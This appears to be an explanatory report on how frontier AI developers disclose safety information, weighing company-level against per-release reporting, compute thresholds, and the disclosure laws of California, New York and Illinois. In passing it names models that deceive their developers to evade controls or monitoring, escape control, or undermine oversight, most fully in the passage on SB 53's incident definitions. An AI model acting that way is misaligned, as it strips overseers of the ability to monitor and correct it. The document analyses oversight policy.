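# Company-Level and Per-Release Safety Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers

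## What frontier AI developers disclose, and the two ways of organising it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are the best known. Safety disclosure is what these companies tell outsiders about the dangers of their models and the precautions they take. It covers whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network, what safeguards surround the model, and what has gone wrong. The companies began disclosing this information by choice, and laws now require some of it. According to ARI (2026), a US policy group, by August 2026 three states had enacted statutes on safety frameworks, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and Congress was weighing its own measures.

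Developers can organise safety reporting in two ways. Per-release disclosure attaches a safety document to each new or substantially changed model. Company-level disclosure covers all of a developer's models and practices, and is due on a regular schedule or when something important changes, whether or not the developer releases a model. It can take the form of a standing record, a single company-wide file that the developer keeps up to date.

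### The models and the documents

"Frontier model" loosely means one of the most capable models of the day. Because a law needs a measurable threshold, legislators have mostly defined the term by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

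California's threshold of 10^26 training operations is a proxy for danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which argues that the law should target companies instead of models, notes that no finding in machine-learning research ties catastrophic danger to that particular number. The EU AI Act's threshold is ten times lower. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), its safety requirements apply to a company that used at least 10^25 operations to train a model it deploys in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A model can therefore fall under the European rules but not the Californian ones. California's threshold may also change, because the Department of Technology must give the legislature recommendations on updating the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that (State of California,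 *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. State law calls the release document a "transparency report", and a system card that contains the required items satisfies the duty. The law requires fairly little, namely the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use and, for large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Actual cards include much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model offered with two levels of safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages and covers tests in seven areas, from cyberattack skills to the model's own welfare. It reports that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon,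 but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

A safety framework is a company's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across all its models. It mainly sets out rules rather than test results. The California Legislature defines "catastrophic" as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, traces the practice to September 2023 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counts twelve companies with a framework by December 2025. Nine of the twelve frameworks name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company promises stronger protection. OpenAI's, for example, has two. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before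 release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development.

A framework tells outsiders more when its commitments are firmly worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Much of the weakness came from phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to check later whether a company kept its word. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

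Neither a system card nor a framework gives a current picture of the whole company. A system card covers one release, and a framework sets out procedures without reporting the results of applying them. Anthropic fills this gap with a risk report, which covers all its models and appears on its own schedule. The August 2026 edition describes the company's models and actions as of July 15. The system card that followed on September 1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as low, up from very low. The card only outlines the argument for the new rating and refers to the August report for the full reasoning.

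Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including unreleased models. Engineers use them to write code, run experiments and monitor other models. Under California law, a model is deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so internal use alone does not require a transparency report. However, models can pose risks before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that Astra's hacking ability required the company to put safeguards in place even for use by its own staff. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored its tool use with a system that alerts people who can stop the work, and restricted access for an initial period before wider internal use. OpenAI published the card on September 3, the day it released Astra, after internal use had begun.

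### Who reads the documents

Regulators read these documents to see whether a company has met its legal duties, and customers have started to read them too. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a law firm's note for employers, advises them to ask AI vendors whether they comply with the state's law, and predicts that vendors will repeat their legal disclosures in system cards. Stelling and colleagues add investors, who may want to know their exposure, and civil society groups, who can use gaps in disclosure in their campaigns.

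The general public mostly relies on others to read these disclosures. The blog post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains Anthropic's card to a broad audience and describes the August risk report as highly relevant. Because its author has reviewed so many cards in quick succession, the post concentrates on what changed. That is a sensible way to read a series of 200-page documents, and it suggests that complete documents may be the wrong format for regular readers. Other intermediaries compare companies over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally as danger thresholds came near. Readers could not learn this from a single system card, because it requires comparing company policy at two dates.

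Outside evaluators both read developers' disclosures and contribute to them. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, and Anthropic cites its results in the card. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers a closer arrangement, in which assessors work inside the company. It assumes that they share their full findings with the developer's staff, while the public may receive anything from no report to detailed, continuing ones. Some such arrangement seems necessary if disclosure is to be more than self-description. Brundage et al. (2026) observe that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether the leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and neither company-level nor per-release reporting solves that problem by itself.

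### Four choices that the debate runs together

"Regulate the company" and "regulate the model" each combine several decisions that a legislature can make separately.

The trigger is the fact that brings a developer under the law, and the usual candidate is training compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives three reasons: compute correlates strongly with ability for a given type of model, it is fairly simple to define and verify, and a high threshold spares small developers. The alternative is spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer, as an illustration, a law covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They distinguish the trigger from the substance of a law, which is what a covered company must do.

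A legislature also has to decide whether a report should cover a model or a company. A report on one model can describe its abilities and safeguards, while a report on a company can cover matters that belong to no single model, such as how it vets new staff or protects its research secrets. Some reports fall between the two. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a family of three models, and Anthropic's card covers one model in two configurations.

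A report can fall due at release, on a fixed schedule, or after a material change, which is a change in a model, a safeguard or a risk large enough to call for a new or updated report. Reporting at release depends on what counts as a new model. A fixed schedule can leave a serious development unreported for months. Reporting after a material change depends on a judgement of what is material, which the developer will initially make. Rules can easily combine these triggers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises it, a signatory sends the AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market, and reassesses its company-wide framework at least every twelve months.

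Developers can update a release document after launch. OpenAI made six entries in the change log of the Astra card within four weeks of launch. It corrected the results of a health benchmark, rewrote a passage on how the model reasons about being graded, and added appendices on two further models and on a new agent product. By the end of September 2026 the card partly served as a standing record, though it covered only one family of models and included nothing about the rest of the company.

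The last choice is who receives the information. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed sending details of training and development only to governments, while also sharing risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts. An analysis for the California Assembly records that legislators removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements and had companies send confidential summaries to a state office instead. A company-wide report that only an agency sees may tell the public less than an ordinary system card, which is easy to overlook when defending company-level disclosure as more transparent.

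A law can use a model to decide which companies it covers and still apply its duties to the company as a whole. Suppose a state covers every company that has ever trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Alder, a hypothetical developer, trained one in 2025 and has since released only small models, well below that threshold. Alder must report every six months on all its models, including two that only its own engineers use, and give notice within thirty days if it removes a major safeguard. It sends the full report to a state office and posts a shortened version on its website. Alder is covered because of one model, but none of its duties are specific to that model, and a new release does not by itself make anything due. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step. A law could also do the reverse, selecting companies by their spending and requiring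 one document per model.

### What is in dispute

Apart from what should trigger disclosure, the disagreement is only about what should happen to release documents if developers also keep a standing record.

A company-level record could replace system cards, in which case a release would prompt at most an update to the record. The two could also exist side by side and serve different purposes, as Anthropic's risk reports and system cards do now. Or the record could remain a background document for readers who want context, while the system card continues to be the main disclosure.

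*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) compares a section on internal use in each system card with a separate periodic report. The section is more convenient for the developer, but it can be limited to the internal models that helped build the released one. The paper favours regular reports because they cover every internal deployment and don't depend on the company continuing to publish cards. That reasoning is strong for models that have no release date, but it applies less easily to a hospital or bank that is deciding this week whether to adopt a new model and wants its test results.

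Three tests help in choosing among the arrangements. The first is burden, meaning the work a reporting scheme requires of developers and readers, weighed against what the readers learn from it. The second is integration of records, meaning whether a reader can move between a company's framework, release documents and company-wide reports and tell which statement is current. The third is enforcement, meaning whether an authority can find out that a report is late, missing or false, and then act on it.

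## The 2025 proposal to regulate the company, and the case for reporting by model

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, made the leading case for the company-level approach in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their main example of the opposite approach is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan set aside most of the argument about the bill's duties and object that it used a property of the model to decide when those duties applied.

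Under the 2025 proposal, the law would cover large developers, and its requirements would address a developer's activities as a whole. The proposal is presented as exploratory and keeps a supporting role for rules about models and uses. One concern it raises about rules on uses is that they affect so many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, defined a regulated decision so broadly that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment. Another concern is that customers can do little about a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training.

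Some of the proposal's arguments concern the trigger for regulation and others concern the content of the reports, and a reader can accept either set without the other. Even if training compute is a bad way to pick out dangerous models, system cards may still be a good way to report on them.

### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

A law that counts training operations relies on compute largely determining what a model can do. CSET says the correlation is strong for a given type of model, but in September 2024 OpenAI released a new type, o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to work through a question before answering. It also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They infer this from a Microsoft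 paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, and they warn that the figure could be mistaken. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in the same subjects. Coding skill matters for cyberattacks, so the threshold was probably missing models that a regulator would want to know about.

One reason is that some operations improve a model more than others. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the reasoning training behind one version of o1 took less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had used for GPT-4o's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The reasoning training nevertheless produced a large gain in capability. A law that compares a model's total operations with a threshold will therefore underrate a model with a lot of reasoning training.

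A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses when answering a question. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the caps evaluators place on this compute changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. A count of training operations doesn't measure these effects. Ball and Ramakrishnan extend the point to systems in which dozens or hundreds of small models work in parallel. They see no reason to assume that such a system is safer than one large model just because each small model took little compute to train.

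Counting the operations is also difficult. Developers train models on synthetic data that other models generate, and a legislature would have to decide whether the compute for generating it counts, and how to treat runs that fail and restart from a saved copy and models that keep learning after release. The hardest of Ball and Ramakrishnan's cases involves automated research. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor that stays below the threshold. The legislature would have to decide whether the successor is covered because the original model was, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could answer all these questions. They worry that it would have to do so precisely, that states with different answers could disagree about whether the same model is covered,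 and that companies could tune their training to stay just under the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less suitable over time, because more models exceed it and a given level of ability takes less compute to reach. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028, and many of those will be nowhere near the frontier by then. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but cautions that these estimates are very uncertain.

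Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the compute needed for it falls by a factor of *k* each year. After *t* years, a developer needs 3 × 10^26 / *k*^*t* operations. The requirement falls to the threshold of 10^26 after one year if *k* is 3, and after a little under six months if *k* is 10. After that, a developer can build a model with the ability without crossing the threshold.

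Legislators can answer that the training-compute threshold should be kept up to date. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend its thresholds and names algorithmic efficiency as a reason for doing so, whereas California's law only requires a yearly reassessment. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating would solve the problem, because if reasoning training and answering-time compute drive progress, training compute becomes a worse guide wherever the threshold is set.

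*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute appealed to regulators. Large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, which governments can track, and the size of a run roughly predicted the resulting model's ability. Regulators could therefore see advances coming, but they lose much of that warning when progress comes from sources other than larger pretraining runs.

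### Triggers based on dangerous abilities

An alternative is to regulate dangerous models, whatever their size. The Center for Data Innovation favours a version of this. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing, write and keep revising a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks the laws address.

Ball and Ramakrishnan have two objections to a law that depends on model properties such as a tendency to deceive. First, researchers still disagree about how to measure these properties and which results should cause alarm, so the law would need to settle the question it was meant to help investigate. Second, these properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

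Their other objection is that a company is better off not looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks.

Ability-based triggers give companies an incentive to look away from dangerous abilities, but companies do not always act on it. They already apply such triggers to themselves through their safety frameworks, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills called for safeguards even among its own staff. But a company that writes its own trigger can soften it later, so an honest finding carries less risk for the company than it would under a statute. An outside tester would weaken the incentive to look away. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some room for an ability-based trigger where a model clearly shows a highly dangerous ability, and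 they advise caution in drafting it.

### The compute figures of December 2026

Until recently, the argument that frontier models could fall below a compute threshold relied on guesses about models such as o1-mini. Anthropic has now published firmer evidence. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers agree on limits at which each would hold back, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which gives Anthropic's loss figures and describes the measure's drawbacks.

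The main drawback is the one Ball and Ramakrishnan found in training compute. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models. A lower loss means better prediction, and the capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
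| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable.

IT之家 also reports a disclosure relevant to the statutes, that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This makes it roughly comparable with California's definition, which also counts later training. The figure may still differ from the statutory count, since the statement leaves open questions such as how to treat synthetic data.

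Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, quotes the wording as covering models "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". So in 2026 a company could advance the state of the art with a model that California's law does not count as a frontier model, and releasing it would not in itself have required a transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan had thought the most powerful models of the next few years would probably pass any threshold drawn in 2025, which would make missing models less of a problem than covering too many. But the law's threshold has still missed at least some frontier models.

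Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations, and a single model above that threshold makes its developer a frontier developer. The company's general duties would then continue, but the duty to report on each release would apply only to its largest models. The threshold can therefore select companies fairly well even if it selects releases badly, at least while every leading company trains something very large. A company that kept all its models below 10^26 would not be covered at all, however much it spent.

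The statement also does not show that compute no longer matters. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Nesov roughly calculates that if the first Fable model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods make each operation about three times as productive, a developer would still need 10^26 to reproduce it. Both inputs are an outsider's guesses, and further improvement would bring the requirement below 10^26. But the calculation leaves open the possibility that today's most dangerous abilities appear only above the compute threshold.

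Kaplan adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Nesov first estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations, and now uses a figure about a quarter of that. If a careful outsider can be wrong by that much, a regulator needs the company's own records to tell whether a model crosses the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would bring the smaller Claude models back in, but it could also hurt smaller developers. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his objection that it would impose costs on smaller developers and so help their better-funded rivals. Sacks also put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, over ten times what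 Anthropic reports for most of its 2026 releases. A simple way to protect small companies is to add a condition about company size, as California already does with revenue for its heavier duties. Company size then does much to determine which developers the law covers.

### Covering companies by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company rather than its individual models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on large and varied data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of general abilities that match or surpass typical human thinking. A legislature could instead count only spending on compute, require both a large model and a large budget, or require just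 one of the two.

The 2025 proposal defends regulating the company by comparing banks with drug companies. US law regulates drugs largely product by product, which the proposal considers sensible because a drug maker's later actions do not usually make a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. A failure in a bank's internal processes, however, can make a safe product risky overnight. The proposal likens AI developers to banks because they go on operating their models after release, and a model with hidden faults might help build the next one or monitor the company's security. It also argues that legislators can understand corporate budgets more easily than training methods, and that the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

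The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of academics wrote for the governor in June 2025, was more skeptical of developer-level thresholds. It considered generic ones, such as the number of employees, generally undesirable, and preferred training compute in combination with other measures. Headcount is a poor guide because a small team can train a powerful model while a large retailer trains none. Research spending on general-purpose AI is much closer to the activity that causes concern, so the report's criticism applies less to the billion-dollar trigger. Still, a developer that reached the frontier cheaply would escape a spending test, just as o1-mini would have escaped a compute test.

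A year after California passed its law, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues (2026) on implementing it, still listed which companies to cover among the choices that will shape the regime for years. Ball advised on the report and has since joined OpenAI.

The first objection Ball and Ramakrishnan raise to their own proposal is that a developer could evade it by dividing its research among subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. Company law lets courts look behind a sham subsidiary, labour law can treat linked firms as one employer, and banking law has tests for who really controls a business. They also count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so a developer that split itself up would be easy to notice.

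That works well against fake subsidiaries, but it helps less with bookkeeping. A large technology company would have to say which engineers and data centres belong to covered research, which raises questions similar to those about counting operations. These questions matter less if the companies spend far more than the threshold, because the classification of a particular expense would not affect whether they are covered. Compute thresholds no longer have that advantage, because important models are now close to the threshold or below it.

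The more serious difficulty is dangerous models behind the frontier. If the ability to help design a biological weapon spreads to cheap models, a law aimed at the largest developers will miss many of the people who can do harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they do not have "any very good answer" to this, but argue that rules for the leading companies would still be necessary because the newest risks would appear there first. A second company-level law might cover the next tier while it remains small. Beyond that, they see restrictions on using or possessing powerful models as a possibility, but regard them as a danger to personal liberty and doubt they would work without cooperation between countries. They have more confidence in strengthening hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against attack.

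This concession limits what a company-level record can do, but it is hardly a reason to prefer system cards. A developer too small to meet a spending threshold would often be too small to meet a compute threshold as well, and neither rule would then require it to publish a document. The objection applies to high thresholds of any kind.

Few people seem to have answered the paper directly. *AI Policy Tuesday* (2025) announces a September talk in which Wim Howson Creutzberg presented the paper's case and commented on the surrounding discussion. Policymakers have begun to think in similar terms. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, describes recommendations that the state's governor set out in the autumn of 2026. They would place every major AI company under continuing oversight by independent evaluators and allow California to cap the compute that a company uses to have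 AI systems do AI research. Such a cap could not apply to a single model, because it limits what the company does with all its machines together. The legislature has yet to act on the recommendations.

### What counts as a new model

A rule that requires a report for each new model has to define "new," because developers sometimes fine-tune an existing model, combine several, or build new scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) around one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a strict definition would require full disclosure after every small change to a model's weights (the numbers set in training) or to how customers access it. A looser definition would need a general test of which changes are important, and nobody knows enough about where the risks come from to write that test with confidence.

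Product names do not reliably show whether a model is new. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep pretraining existing models and release later stages under new numbers, and that one Claude Opus model may derive partly from the larger Mythos. These are guesses from published loss curves, but if they are right, models with different names can be closely related, and a law would need to say how much further training makes a new model. OpenAI also seems unsure where to draw this line, since it adds later models to the Astra card as appendices.

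Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks that no definition of a model would capture. A company might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains powerful models of its own. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures. In each case, every system card the company had published could still be accurate. The Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened their pledges, which is a real example of the last of these risks.

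Other risks come from using models together. In one of the proposal's examples, a company's most capable model can carry out long tasks on its own but has no dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weaker model has that knowledge but little ability to act on it. Each might look acceptable in its own release document, and the danger would come from combining them. This is a strong argument for a report on the whole company, however well the release documents are written. It shows that those documents are incomplete, but not that they are unnecessary.

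### Reports at intervals, and when something important happens

Under their alternative, a covered developer would regularly report whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or deploying, and what tests and precautions it had used. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in ability or a substantial added risk of severe harm, whether it described that decision as releasing a new model, changing an old one, or trying a different way of training. They say no legal consequence would then depend on where one model ends and another begins.

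That is true, but part of the difficulty remains, because the developer must now decide whether a decision is major and whether a gain is substantial. A company might let an existing model spend ten times as much compute on each task without releasing anything new. AISI's results suggest that this could still raise what the model can do. A rule about new models would probably not cover the change. The rule about major decisions could, but only if the company judged the gain to be substantial and said so.

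Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that new abilities are still hard to detect and measure, but reply that this difficulty comes from the subject itself rather than from an artificial category. They are right that "does this raise the risk?" is a better question than "is this a new model?", but outsiders can seldom check the answer. They can see when a product goes on sale, but not when a company meets to discuss a new training method and decides that the matter is not major. The proposal therefore depends much more than a release rule does on a regulator with access to internal records, or on penalties for wrong judgements.

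### The case for a document with each release

The best reason to keep system cards is that releases are visible. When a developer announces a model, a customer, journalist or rival can notice within hours that the card is missing, so enforcing publication requires no special access. A missed twice-yearly report is just as easy to notice, but there are only two chances a year to notice one, and a company under pressure can postpone an awkward subject until the next report. Outsiders also have some leverage at a launch, because the company wants customers and good publicity that day.

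Most people's exposure to a model also begins at its release. A bank that gives a new model access to its records takes on risk immediately, and a company-level report on the developer's models as of a date in the previous quarter may not mention it. The argument for reporting by model is weaker for dangers that begin inside the developer, because a document timed to the release may come weeks after staff started using the model.

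Findings also need to identify the model tested. AISI's work on compute limits implies that a test result means little unless the reader knows which model produced it and how much compute the evaluators allowed. If a company-wide report found "some of our models" capable of advanced hacking, a customer couldn't tell whether the model they use was one of them. Naming the model also lets other researchers repeat a test and dispute the result. Kaplan could show that pretraining loss is a misleading measure only because there were separate figures for GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. A single number for OpenAI as a whole would have hidden the pattern.

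System cards only partly allow readers to compare models. Developers choose their own tests and testing conditions, so two cards may report results for the same ability that are not comparable. Successive cards from one company are easier to compare, provided it keeps its methods stable. A standard set of tests would help, and a legislature could require one in either company-level or per-release reports, but the results would still have to be listed by model.

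Some legal scholars would go further and have governments keep a register of frontier models. Most legal systems require companies to register before doing business and cars to be registered before they go on the road, so that the state knows they exist and who is responsible for them. With a similar register of models, a regulator investigating an incident could look up the model involved, its developer and any safety information the law required in the entry. Without one, the regulator may have to begin by asking the company which models it has.

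A register would also worsen the problem of deciding what counts as a new model. A system card can cover a family of three models without much harm, but an official list requires a decision on whether they are one entry or three, and whether a retrained version keeps its number. Errors would affect every rule that relied on the list. Company-level reports could do part of a register's job if each one listed the models that the developer was training, storing and using. That list would in effect be a register, but the company would decide what counted as a separate model.

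Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves suggest a rule that would avoid the need to define a new model in law, though they apply it to model specs, which set out how a developer wants its models to behave. They would let a developer divide its models as it liked, provided that an up-to-date published spec covered every model available to the public. OpenAI could write one spec for everything or several for different products. The same rule would work for test results, with each model on sale needing a current account of its abilities and safeguards. Customers would still have a document about the model they were using, and a change to the model would make that document out of date whether or not the developer called the change a release.

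The rule lets the developer group dissimilar models together and describe them vaguely, so the law would have to specify which findings must appear separately for each model. The rule would also leave out models that are not on sale, unless the developer's periodic report covered them.

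## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI disclosure, and each law combines company-level duties with model-level duties. California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as does most of Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three use the same core template. Whole clauses of California's act reappear in the other two, so its text covers most of a developer's duties in any of the three states. A federal draft would preempt these laws.

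### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, contains the act's full text. The act places some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones only on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

All the duties concern catastrophic risk. To count, the harm must reach a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must come from a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that people planned with a model's help but controlled throughout would probably fall outside the definition.

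| Document | Who owes it | What makes it due | Deadline | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Coverage by the act, a yearly review, or a material change to the framework | 30 days to publish a change, with a justification | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | On or before release | Anyone |
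| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |

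The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased models against theft. It must also cover the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The act sets no minimum standard for any topic. A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, which leaves room for the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in existing frameworks.

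A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Readers should therefore learn why a company has weakened a commitment without comparing the two versions, provided the company considers the change material. For up to 30 days, though, the published framework may differ from the one staff are following.

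Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to release rules mainly because nobody can define a new model well. California's legislators left the definition to the companies. Each large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Outsiders can read this test and see whether the company follows it. But a company with a loose test will have to publish fewer reports, and the act gives the state no obvious way to challenge the test if the company publishes and follows it. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they do not need a framework, so they do not have to publish a test.

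The summaries of internal-use risk can cover models that never reach the public. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models inside the company. It can set another reasonable schedule by writing to the office, without needing the office's consent. The duty covers only assessments the company has carried out, so a company that assesses little will have little to summarise, though its framework must explain how it assesses internal use.

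The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

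This definition leaves out some events that a government would want to hear about. If foreign spies copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident. The act's whistleblower provisions use a slightly broader definition, which also counts theft of weights that leads to property damage.

The public sees only the framework and the transparency report. California's public records law does not cover the internal-use summaries or the incident reports. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an aggregated, anonymous report on incidents each year. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five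 years.

### How far the company-wide duties reach

SB 53 therefore combines company-level and per-release duties. A single training run above 10^26 operations brings a company under the act, and its revenue determines the extent of its duties. A large developer must maintain its framework and report on internal use whether or not it releases a model. The act requires a transparency report for each release and an incident report when an incident occurs.

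A developer does not have to assess all its models together in any document. Its reports could therefore all omit a danger that arises only when two models are combined, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, unless the developer chose to study the combination.

The company-wide duties are also limited to frontier models. The framework has to apply to the developer's "frontier models", and the summaries concern internal use of them. Incident reports are mandatory only for frontier models, although the act encourages developers to report incidents with others. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. If California would count the operations as Anthropic does, those models fall outside the mandatory part of Anthropic's framework and its quarterly summaries, as well as the transparency report requirement.

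California's definition covers any company that "has trained" a frontier model, so Alder, the hypothetical developer that trained one large model in 2025 and only small ones since, seems to remain a frontier developer indefinitely. If its revenue is high enough, it must keep a framework and send summaries about the 2025 model for as long as it uses that model internally. It does not have to report to the state on the two newer models that only its engineers use, which may be more capable. The company-level law imagined earlier would have required it to report on all of these models.

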